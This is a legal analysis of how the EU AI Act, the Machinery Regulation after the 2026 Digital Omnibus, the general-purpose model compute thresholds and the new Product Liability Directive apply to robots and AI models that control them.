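The fourth condition suits mechanical changes better than changes to a neural network. A factory might retrain its robot's vision system on its own images, without the manufacturer's involvement, and make the robot worse at recognising people in dark clothing. The risk has increased, but the obvious remedy is better training, which is neither a guard nor a measure for stability. Recital 26 is broader, since it covers a change that requires "new significant protective measures", and an inspector could argue that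 corrected software is a protective device. Under the article's wording, however, the factory might not count as the manufacturer. The Guide's editors were working on substantial modification, among other topics, in 2026, according to *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* from CECE, the European construction equipment industry group.

Importers and distributors face a lower threshold. Under Article 17, they take on the manufacturer's duties if they change a product in a way that means its compliance "might be affected", even if the change requires no new guard. A dealer who retrained the same vision system before delivering the robot could therefore be treated as its manufacturer, while a factory that retrained it a week after delivery might not.

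## Which AI Act rules still reach machinery after the 2026 amendment

Until July 2026, the manufacturer of a robot with a learned safety function had to prepare for two laws. The Machinery Regulation covered the robot, and the AI Act covered the AI system inside it, because machinery was in Section A of the Act's Annex I. On 27 July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) removed machinery from Section A and added the Machinery Regulation to Section B, where almost none of the high-risk duties apply directly.

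The stacking arm has a learned camera system that stops it when a person comes near. From January 2027, the manufacturer would probably have needed a notified body to assess that system under the Machinery Regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the AI Act's original timetable, under which the high-risk duties for AI in products would have applied from 2 August 2027. The manufacturer would then also have had to show, for example, that it controlled the quality of the system's training data.

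Companies could have combined much of this work. The European Commission's draft guidelines cite articles of the Act that let companies add AI risks to their existing risk and quality management. But manufacturers would still have had to meet two sets of requirements, each with its own standards. The legislators wanted to avoid such overlaps and simplify the rules for a sector with a "specific nature".

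### The articles that still apply

Article 2(2) of the AI Act governs AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) and relate to a Section B product. Only these articles apply to them:

- Article 6(1) itself, which contains the classification test.
- Article 60a, a new article under which member states may let companies test such systems in real-world conditions.
- Articles 102 to 109, which amend EU laws on other products, such as cars and aircraft.
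- Articles 110 to 112, on collective actions by consumers, systems already on the market and reviews of the Act.

Articles 57 to 59 cover regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trial schemes. They apply once the product law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. The earlier text, reproduced in the ETO AGORA database, left out Articles 58 to 60a, 110 and 111.

None of these articles requires manufacturers to make their robots safer. An AI system in a machine can still be high-risk, but that label now mainly brings the system under requirements that the Commission has not yet written.

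The move affects only products that machinery law covers. A household robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi falls under radio law, which is still in Section A.

### The requirements the Commission has to write

The amendment added a duty to Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to the Regulation's Annex III, and the acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on these subjects:

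- the technical requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight
- quality management in the company
- keeping the system's logs
- monitoring after the sale
- reporting serious incidents

The instruction to the Commission on machinery is firmer than the one on aircraft, which are also in Section B. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes aviation rules. For machinery, it must ensure that the requirements "are reflected" and that protection is consistent with the AI Act. It could still adapt the requirements rather than copy them.

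The list leaves out the duties of deployers, the businesses that use an AI system. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an employer must inform workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Article 2(2) makes Article 26 inapplicable to machinery, and the Machinery Regulation's Annex III mainly covers how manufacturers design and build machines. Unless another law provides one, workers beside a robot with a high-risk camera system may have no equivalent right to be informed.

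No draft of the delegated acts appears to be public as of early December 2026. In August, two European Trade Union Confederation officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), wrote in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the Commission had "launched a proposal". However, they then described the duty in the amendment rather than a draft text, and added that nobody yet knew precisely how the requirements would carry over.

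Parliament and Council have two months to object to a delegated act under the Machinery Regulation and can extend that period by two more. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission must adopt the acts by about the start of April 2028, which could leave manufacturers only four months with the final text. If the Commission is late, Article 2(2) does not restore the AI Act's duties in the meantime.

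### From January 2027 to August 2028

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the sensitive uses in the AI Act's Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for Section A products, and the delegated acts for machinery must apply |

Between the first and last of these dates, the Machinery Regulation alone governs most machine-learning safety functions. A notified body has to assess those with "self-evolving behaviour", a phrase whose meaning is still unsettled, and the manufacturer has to meet the Regulation's existing safety requirements. These overlap with the AI Act in some areas, including foreseeable changes in behaviour and protection against corrupted software, but do not include the Act's detailed rules on training data.

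Ståhl and Romani give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so the emergency brake never engages. Because there is no record, nobody can establish afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation's recording requirement for self-evolving machines should give investigators a record to examine, unless a court limits "self-evolving" to systems that keep learning after the sale.

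The high-risk duties would not have applied to machinery before August 2028 even without the move to Section B, because the same amendment postponed them by a year for all products, including lifts and toys. Machinery differs mainly in that its manufacturers do not yet know what will apply afterwards.

Machinery makers may also lose an exemption that toy makers keep. Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, a toy maker can continue selling an existing model after August 2028 without meeting the new duties. That exemption covers only duties in the AI Act, not those in the Machinery Regulation. Unless the delegated acts contain a similar exemption, every stacking arm sold after those acts apply may have to meet the new requirements, however old the model.

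During the transition, the amendment lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. Authorities presume that an AI system conforming to those standards meets the machinery requirements for high-risk AI. This will help little until more standards exist. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to limit their liability, on the state of science and technology.

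### Whether the bans and disclosure duties still apply

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices, and Article 50 requires companies to disclose certain uses of AI, for example by telling people that they are talking to an AI system. Neither article is on the list in Article 2(2), so on a literal reading neither applies to high-risk AI in a machine.

Suppose a factory robot has two AI systems. One uses a camera to stop the arm. It is a safety component, and it is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it needs third-party assessment. The other rates workers' moods from their faces and reports the ratings to a manager. Article 5 bans AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The mood system is not a safety component, so Article 2(2) does not affect it and the ban applies.

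If the supplier builds both functions into one AI system, that system is high-risk because of its safety function, and on the literal reading the ban no longer applies to it. Similarly, the robot's voice assistant has to disclose that it is AI if it is a separate system, but perhaps not if the same system also keeps the robot away from people.

The literal reading has some support. Article 2(2) uses the word "only", and the Commission's draft guidelines repeat it without an exception for the bans. Recital 42 of the amendment also limits the provisions that apply to AI-enabled machines to those in Article 2(2).

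On the other hand, "only" cannot be completely literal. Article 6(1) cannot work without Article 3, which defines an AI system, and Article 113, which sets the dates, but neither is on the list. A defender of the literal reading could answer that these two articles merely make the listed ones usable, which a ban does not do.

Article 111(2), which is on the list, exempts older high-risk systems "without prejudice to the application of Article 5". This suggests that the legislators expected Article 5's bans to apply to high-risk systems generally. But Article 111(2) also covers Section A products, so it may only preserve the bans where they already apply.

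The amendment's purpose is a better argument that the Article 5 bans still apply to machinery. The legislators moved machinery to prevent overlaps, and machinery law has no ban on emotion recognition for Article 5 to overlap with. It would also be strange if a supplier could make a banned practice lawful by adding a safety function to the same software. The Court of Justice considers context and purpose as well as wording, so it would probably apply the bans. Whether Article 50 still applies is less certain, because the Machinery Regulation has its own rules on how some machines communicate with people, and the legislators could have meant to leave disclosure to that regulation.

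The problem may not arise until August 2028. Article 6(1) does not apply before then, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that its AI system is already "classified" under it. On that view, the bans and disclosure duties apply to all AI in machines for now.

EUROGIP describes the move as removing the "technical obligations" for high-risk AI, which fits the view that the bans remain. But neither EUROGIP nor Ahmadi and Haas discuss whether Articles 5 and 50 still apply to high-risk AI in machines. The Commission could answer this question in its final classification guidelines.

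### Robots that allocate work

A robot's AI can also be high-risk because of a sensitive use. For example, a warehouse robot might assign tasks based on each worker's past performance. Annex III of the AI Act lists this use, so the system is high-risk under Article 6(2). Article 2(2) limits the Act only for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), so all the high-risk duties apply to this robot's AI from 2 December 2027.

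The position is less clear if the same AI system also keeps the robot from hitting people, which makes it high-risk by both routes. For Section A products, the amendment specifies which assessment procedure the provider follows in such a case, but it has no matching rule for Section B. Read literally, Article 2(2) would remove the duties for the sensitive use as well. It makes more sense to apply that limit only to what follows from Article 6(1), since machinery law does not deal with unfair treatment at work.

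The campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects in *The AI Omnibus* that AI in machinery can affect the pace of work and the allocation of tasks, and that machinery law was not designed for such risks. Annex III covers some of these risks, but it does not clearly cover a robot that sets one fast pace for a whole team without assessing anyone individually.

### The dispute over the move

Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws in Section A to Section B. In its April negotiating mandate, the Council of the EU (2026) recorded "no support" among member states for such a radical change, which would largely exempt those sectors from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. About three weeks later, negotiators agreed to move only machinery law. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standard-setting, describes the machinery amendment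 as a late addition that remained contentious for a long time. The European Parliament approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, welcomed the result. Its *AI omnibus* (2026) says manufacturers will avoid "double conformity assessment", which it estimates would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year. The estimate is based on a March 2025 study of AI standards by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel.

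The figure is a maximum, and the study predates the proposal to amend the Act. The saving also depends on the delegated acts. If the Commission carries over every requirement on its list, manufacturers will still pay for data controls, documentation and monitoring, and will save only the cost of duplicated work. A much larger saving would probably mean weaker requirements.

IndustriAll Europe, the federation of manufacturing unions, asked during the negotiations whether there was any evidence of a disproportionate burden, and warned of "dangerous loopholes" where workers' lives were at stake. It also sees a longer trend, noting that legislators cut the categories of machinery subject to third-party assessment from 25 to six in the 2023 negotiations on the Machinery Regulation. Those six, listed in Part A of the Regulation's Annex I, always need assessment by a notified body.

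Consumer groups made a similar case. BEUC's *Preserving the scope of the AI Act* (2026), a joint letter signed by ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, and others, asked the institutions to keep Annex I intact. After the deal, BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) welcomed the decision to keep toys and medical devices under the Act but regretted the treatment of machinery.

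These critics are right that machinery law is not a full substitute today. Their concern about physical safety is weaker than their concern about data, bias and workers' rights, because machinery law exists to prevent injuries and already has some rules on machine learning. Ståhl and Romani also argue that the Act already had mechanisms to prevent duplication. The legislators accept that these mechanisms exist, since the amendment requires the Commission to publish guidelines on using them for Section A products.

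### The surgical robot

A surgical robot has powered arms, like a factory robot, but it is also a medical device, and medical device law is still in Section A. *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption*, by the law firm Sidley Austin, considers whether the robot's manufacturer can benefit from the move to Section B.

Sidley suggests assessing each AI function separately. AI that moves the arm, avoids collisions or limits force may arguably belong to machinery. AI that analyses images, recognises tissue or recommends treatment is much more likely to belong to the medical device. Containing machinery is therefore unlikely to exempt the whole robot from the AI Act, and its manufacturer might have to follow different assessment procedures for different functions.

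On this approach, the high-risk duties would apply directly to the tissue-recognition system from August 2028, while the delegated acts under the Machinery Regulation would cover the force limiter. This division is hard to maintain in practice because the two functions can work together. If the arm reduces its force when the tissue-recognition system identifies an artery, an error in either function could injure the patient.

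The whole robot is also arguably a medical device, because the manufacturer sells it as one product for surgery and the arm has no other use. EU medical device law requires a device to be safe for staff as well as patients, so even a system that keeps the arm from hitting a nurse helps meet a medical device requirement. The Machinery Regulation does not apply to a risk that a more specific EU law covers. On this view, machinery law would cover little of the robot's AI, and the high-risk duties would apply directly to AI safety components throughout the robot.

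Article 2(2) does not specify what happens when laws in both sections cover the same product. Sidley advises manufacturers to assume that clinically relevant AI remains subject to the high-risk requirements. Manufacturers would be prudent to assume the same for the AI that moves the arm, because preparing for the AI Act will cover most of what the delegated acts are likely to require.

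## Foundation models built into robots and other products

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to AI systems, while separate duties cover general-purpose AI models, which one company trains and many others build into their products. Article 2(2) limits how much of the Act applies to high-risk AI systems in machinery, cars, aircraft and other Section B products, but it does not limit the duties for general-purpose models. A company that makes a language model therefore keeps its duties even if a manufacturer builds the model into a factory robot. The manufacturer still has to find out whether the model counts as general-purpose, because that affects what information the supplier must give it.

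### General-purpose models and general-purpose systems

Under Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. The definition applies regardless of how the company sells the model. It includes models trained by large-scale self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, but does not require this method. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

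Article 3(66) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI system as an AI system that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or inside other systems. A large language model is a general-purpose AI model, and an all-purpose chatbot that runs on it is a general-purpose AI system. If a toy company puts the same model into a doll that only tells bedtime stories, the model is still general-purpose, but the doll's AI system is not.

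Providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build the models into their systems, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

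### The Commission's compute thresholds

Article 3(63) sets no numerical threshold for general-purpose AI models, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative test. A model should count as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), images from text or video from text. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

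The compute figure is based on a recital of the Act, which treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and were trained on a large amount of data. Training such a model typically takes about 10²³ FLOP. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it considers that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

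A speech transcriber trained with 10²⁴ FLOP meets both parts of the test, but it is not general-purpose if transcribing is all it does well. A model that fails the test is still general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality, and it may use benchmarks in future.

The Act itself sets a higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, meaning that harm from the most capable models could spread widely through the products that use them. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by pointing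 to its safeguards. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Under the European Commission's threshold, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original poses systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, such as the data it added, unless the original poses systemic risk, in which case the heavier duties also apply.

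### How a vision-language-action model moves a robot

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs robot movements. It typically works in a loop:

1. An image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, converts the camera image into lists of numbers.
2. A language model processes those numbers together with the words of the instruction.
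3. The model outputs an action, such as a small change in the gripper's position and angle and a command to open or close it.
4. The robot moves, the camera takes a new image and the loop starts again.

Developers use two main designs for the third step. An autoregressive model generates the action one token at a time, as a language model generates text, but each token stands for an amount of movement. A diffusion model starts from random numbers and refines them repeatedly until they form a movement.

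The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes an example of each design. OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, adapts an existing vision-language model and outputs its actions as tokens. Octo's developers built it specifically for robots and trained it on 800,000 recorded episodes of robots at work. It has only 93 million parameters and generates actions with a diffusion component.

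OpenVLA completes about six loops per second on a single high-end graphics card for home computers, so a small company can run it.

### Whether a model that only outputs movements is general-purpose

A model that outputs only movements fails the indicative test, however much compute its developers used, because it does not generate language, images or video. The European Commission's closest example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to play chess or video games, which also chooses actions in response to a situation. The Commission considers that model outside the definition because of its outputs, and adds that its narrow set of tasks confirms this.

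That second reason fits some robot models badly. A model that can fold towels, load a dishwasher and open doors is much less narrow than a chess program. A supplier could also license it to the makers of many different robots, which is the kind of integration Article 3(63) describes. The article does not mention language.

A supplier could answer that all these tasks amount to moving objects. Robot training also relies mostly on recorded demonstrations, whereas the recital behind the 10²³ figure refers to self-supervision. The European Commission treats a model that fails the test as general-purpose only in exceptional cases, so a model that only outputs movements is probably not general-purpose today. That conclusion is weakest for a model that works on many robots and handles most household tasks.

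Adding movement to the list of outputs would not solve the problem. Octo accepts instructions as words or as pictures of the goal and works with robots that move in different ways, yet it has less than a tenth of the one billion parameters mentioned in the recital. Compute may therefore be a weaker indicator of generality in robot models than in language models.

Some robot models also write text. *InstructVLA* (2025) describes one trained for written reasoning as well as manipulation. Such a model meets the output half of the test, so its status depends on its training compute. A robot maker probably cannot change this by hiding the text from customers, because the test depends on what the model can generate.

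### OpenVLA's compute under different counting rules

The OpenVLA team published enough data to work out the compute, as few commercial developers do. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the final robot training took 64 Nvidia A100 chips 14 days, or 21,500 chip-hours. One of the methods that the European Commission accepts multiplies the number of chips *N*, the time in seconds *L*, the peak speed of each chip *H* and the average share of that speed in use *U*:

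*C* = *N* · *L* · *H* · *U*

In one of its examples, the Commission assumes a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for an A100 and a utilisation of 50%. With the same assumptions, OpenVLA's robot training comes to 21,500 × 3,600 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly an eighth of the threshold.

But OpenVLA's language component is Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained on two trillion tokens of text. For large language models of this type, the Commission approximates compute as 6 · *P* · *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. This gives 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹², or 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Adding the robot training brings the total to about 9.6 × 10²², just short of 10²³.

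| What counts | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot training alone | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | Well below 10²³ |
| Language model plus robot training | 9.6 × 10²² FLOP | Just below 10²³ |
| Robot training as a share of the language model's compute | 14% | Below one third |

The total is too close to the threshold to establish whether OpenVLA crosses it. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, and the total falls short of 10²³ by much less than that. OpenVLA also contains image encoders that others had already trained, and including the compute used to train them could push the total over.

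It is not entirely clear that the earlier training counts. For the 10²³ test, the Commission counts compute that contributes directly to "parameter updates in the model". Meta's training produced most of OpenVLA's parameters, so the natural reading includes it. However, the Commission expressly includes the training of existing weights only in its explanation of cumulative compute, a broader measure that it uses for the 10²⁵ threshold.

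Cumulative compute also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a robot company generates artificial videos of kitchens and trains its model on them, the compute for the videos counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold but apparently not the 10²³ one. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and the compute used to train the larger model does not count. A company that distils a large model to fit a robot's onboard computer could therefore end up below a threshold that the larger model exceeds.

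Newer models can use less compute for the robot stage. InstructVLA's two training phases took about 27 and 12 hours on 64 A100 chips, or about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a ninth of OpenVLA's figure. The smallest language models in the Commission's annex, with 0.6 to 1.5 billion parameters, took between 1.3 and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Nearly all the compute for a robot model of this kind therefore goes into training the language model.

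The one-third rule will rarely affect robot makers that adapt another company's model. OpenVLA's developers would have needed about 2.4 times as much compute to reach a third of Llama 2's, and nearly 290 times as much to reach a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present, though a commercial developer with a very large collection of robot recordings and a small starting model could still meet it.

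The result is different if one company trains both the language model and the robot model. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider that retrains its own general-purpose language model to control robots therefore probably keeps its duties, even if the retrained version outputs only movements. It also cannot avoid them by selling the model only as part of its own products, because that counts as placing the model on the market.

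A robot maker can also become the provider of a model that it neither trained nor modified. If a company supplies a general-purpose model outside the EU, and a robot maker then sells robots with that model in the EU, the company that supplied the model is normally its provider. But if that company has clearly excluded the EU market, for example in its licence, the European Commission considers the robot maker to be the provider.

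### From the model maker to the user

Article 25 of the AI Act divides responsibility among businesses that contribute to the same high-risk AI system. If a company sells a wheeled robot that greets visitors in office lobbies and answers their questions using another firm's language model, the model maker must meet the duties for general-purpose models. The robot maker is the provider of the AI system, which is not high-risk.

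One customer then uses the robot to interview job applicants and rank them. Recruitment is one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, so the system becomes high-risk. Under Article 25(1), a business takes on the provider's duties in any of these cases:

- It puts its own name or trade mark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
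- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The customer becomes the provider because it has changed the intended purpose. It must now document how the system works and show that the training data were suitable, although it built no part of the system.

Article 25(2) requires the original provider to help. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council specified that, where relevant, the robot maker must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the customer targeted technical access for testing.

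The robot maker can avoid the duties to cooperate and to hand over documents by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This opt-out existed before the amendment, but the new wording confirms that it covers both duties. A sentence in the manual might be enough. The customer would still be the provider, with the same duties and no right to help under Article 25(2).

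The customer may also be able to rely on Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a component to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The amendment added "AI model" to the list of components, so model makers are clearly covered. Since the list also includes whole AI systems, the customer could argue that the robot maker owes it an agreement despite the opt-out. A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would leave the opt-out with almost no effect. The claim against the model maker has more support in the wording, but the customer may never have dealt with that company.

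Guidance on these duties is still incomplete. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the Commission's AI Office is also working on guidance about substantial modification. Schnurr's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* suggests that the AI Office publish voluntary model contract terms. These would most help small robot makers, which have little power to negotiate with the large companies that supply their AI models.

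### Open-source suppliers

Many robot makers start from models that anyone can download. The AI Act treats suppliers of such models more leniently under two separate rules, which have different limits.

Providers of open-source general-purpose models need not prepare technical documentation, or information for companies that build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission interprets a model as open-source only if the licence allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute it, the parameters are public, and the provider does not charge for access. A licence limited to research does not qualify, nor does one that requires a further licence above a certain number of users.

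Suppliers may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate. It is unclear whether a ban on every high-risk use would pass this test, because the high-risk class includes exam grading as well as safety systems. A supplier that imposed such a ban might lose the exemption.

Article 25(4) has its own exception for suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models, who do not need a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system. If OpenVLA is a general-purpose model, its developers would therefore need a written agreement with a provider that builds it into a high-risk system. Otherwise, they would have no obligations under either rule.

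The robot maker may therefore have the weakest right to information about the model that directly controls the robot's motors. This matters less for open models, because the robot maker can download the parameters and test the model itself. But it cannot tell from the parameters which situations the training data left out, and this could be the most important thing to know for a robot that works near children.

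### What changes when the robot is machinery

Article 25 does not apply to most industrial robots. Article 2(2) does not list it among the provisions for AI that is high-risk because of its role in machinery, and it is also missing from the list of AI Act rules that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. Unless the Commission goes beyond that list, a manufacturer that uses another company's model in the safety system of a stacking arm will have to get the information it needs by contract.

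The manufacturer still benefits from the duties on general-purpose models, because those apply to the model's maker rather than the provider of the AI system. If the model outputs only movements and is not general-purpose, the AI Act does not require its supplier to give the manufacturer any information. This is a gap in the definitions, because the manufacturer must assess the risks of the whole machine, including the model.

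If the robot is high-risk because of a sensitive use, such as ranking job applicants, Article 25 applies in full.

### Robots sold for every purpose

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents its system as "broadly applicable" and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended and the system is high-risk from the first sale. This rule often determines whether the maker or the customer is responsible. In applying it, the Commission considers contracts, usage policies, manuals and advertising.

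If the maker of the reception robot advertises it as able to "help with any job in your company", that claim covers interviewing applicants, which a robot with a camera and a language model can do. Under the draft, the maker is then the provider of a high-risk system, even if no customer has used the robot for interviews. If the maker had advertised it only for greeting visitors, a customer who used it for interviews would have become the provider. According to Arthur Cox's summary of the draft, human supervision does not change the system's classification.

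The text of the Act supports a good argument that this goes too far. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies, including its context and conditions, and a provider that makes a vague promise has not specified recruitment as a use. The Commission also relies on whether a high-risk use is "feasible and reasonably foreseeable", but in the Act foreseeability is part of the definition of misuse, which the draft distinguishes from intended purpose two paragraphs earlier.

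The consequences could also be excessive. A provider whose robot could be used in recruitment, credit scoring and border control cannot realistically collect suitable training data for all three. The Commission mentions feasibility as a particular case in which the rule applies, but does not make it a condition. Under a strict reading, a vague slogan could therefore make a system high-risk for uses that nobody expects.

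The Commission's approach nevertheless closes a gap. Without it, a maker could sell a robot for every purpose without naming any particular use. A customer who used it for interviews would not have changed its intended purpose, because that purpose already included everything. Article 25(1) would then not make the customer the provider, and the maker could deny that it had ever intended a high-risk use, so nobody would clearly owe the provider's duties. Under the draft, the maker owes those duties unless it excludes the high-risk use, in which case a customer who uses the robot that way takes them over.

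Most makers can cheaply avoid the high-risk class by writing the same exclusion into every document, which limits the overreach. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6* stresses this need for consistency and calls intended purpose an often underdeveloped concept. Small companies that promise more in their advertising than in their manuals are probably most at risk.

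A maker can easily exclude high-risk uses in one sentence, and that sentence also removes its duty to cooperate under Article 25(2). The maker of a general-purpose robot that does this avoids the high-risk class and need not help a customer who ignores the exclusion. A maker that does not exclude those uses is already the provider of a high-risk system. The duty to cooperate therefore matters mainly for systems with a narrow stated purpose, such as a box-counting camera that a customer later uses to rate workers. It will rarely apply to general-purpose robots, even though their customers are the most likely to find new uses.

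More precise descriptions would reduce the problem. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, recommends that providers state the intended purpose of their systems, including generative ones, in precise, testable terms. Inspectors could then judge whether an updated system is still the one the provider assessed. For the reception robot, "answers visitors' questions about rooms and appointments" is testable, while "supports your team" is not. The Commission could encourage such statements in its final guidelines by making feasibility and foreseeability conditions of the rule and requiring makers to block excluded uses in the software where practical.

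## When software and AI models count as products in liability law

A company whose AI model outputs only movements may not have to give a robot maker any information under the AI Act. It may still have to pay compensation if the robot injures someone, because liability law depends on the definition of "product" instead. The EU's definition is in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853). This replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software, which left lawyers unsure whether a program could be a product.

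The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The EU's original 2024 text applied them to products from after 9 December and kept the 1985 rules only for products from before 9 December, so neither directive covered a product launched on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap.

### Why the Directive needs no definition of AI

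Article 4(1) of the Directive defines a product as any movable item, including electricity, raw materials, software and digital manufacturing files (which control machines such as 3D printers). "Movable" is the legal term for property other than land and buildings. An item remains a product after someone installs it in a building or in another product. The articles do not mention AI or robots, but Recital 13 counts operating systems, apps and AI systems as software, whether they run on a device or in the cloud.

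Classification is therefore much easier than under the AI Act. The warehouse arm is a product with any of its five controllers, and so is the control software if a company sells it separately. The arm would still be a product if its manufacturer rewrote the packers' rules as if-then instructions, because the definition of a product does not depend on whether the software makes inferences.

A definition this wide could overreach, so the Directive limits liability in other ways, mainly by the kind of harm. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for these types of damage:

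- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that the owner uses only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

Under the Directive, a worker can claim if a defect makes the arm crush their hand, but the warehouse cannot claim if the arm drops a pallet of the warehouse's goods. Credit scorecards are clearly products under the Directive because they are software, although their status under the AI Act is disputed. However, a borrower wrongly refused a loan cannot claim under the Directive, since recital 24 excludes discrimination and purely financial loss.

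The Directive lists AI systems as an example of software but does not mention AI models. A company that supplies only a model could argue that a file of learned parameters is information, which recital 13 excludes along with e-books, media files and "mere source code". This argument is weak for a model that controls a robot. Nobody reads the parameters for their content, and they cause harm only when a computer runs them, which is how the recital describes damage from software. Digital manufacturing files are a close parallel, because they also contain data that direct a machine. A court would therefore probably treat the model as software. Even if it did not, the model could be a component, since components can be intangible.

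### Components and the manufacturer's control

A component is any item that forms part of a product or connects to it. This includes a "related service", a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. Examples in the recitals are a voice assistant that controls appliances and a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge. The Directive does not cover services in general, but it treats a related service as a component if the product's manufacturer controls it. A robot's speech recognition can therefore be a component even if it runs on a remote server. Internet access is not a related service, though a robot that drops its load when the connection fails could itself be defective.

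A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has one designed or made, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name or trade mark on it. Under Recital 13, software developers, including providers of AI systems under the AI Act, count as manufacturers.

The Directive's newest idea is "manufacturer's control". A product is within its manufacturer's control in either of these cases:

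- The manufacturer adds a component, supplies an update or modifies the product, or it authorises or consents to someone else doing so.
- The manufacturer is able to supply software updates, directly or through another company.

Nearly every robot with an internet connection meets the second condition for years after the sale. The first condition requires real consent, which a robot maker does not give merely by making it technically possible to install another company's software, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it.

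The second condition gives manufacturers an incentive to give up their ability to update old robots, which would leave owners with software that nobody maintains. The Directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, and a manufacturer is liable for missing safety updates only while it has control. Giving up control would not remove all the risk of liability, because a court can still ask whether the robot was safe enough when it left the manufacturer's control.

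### An injury after a remote update

Suppose an Italian company sells a household robot under its own name in 2027. The robot cooks and clears the table, and a US software company supplies the model that controls its arms. In March 2028, the software company sends an improved model to every robot over the internet, as its contract with the robot maker allows. Two days later, one of the robots swings a pan of boiling water into its owner, who is burned.

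The owner can sue the robot maker, which is liable for the whole robot, including any defective component added with the maker's consent. Normally, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product was sold. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a related service within the manufacturer's control. The robot maker authorised the update, so it is liable even though the robot was safe in 2027.

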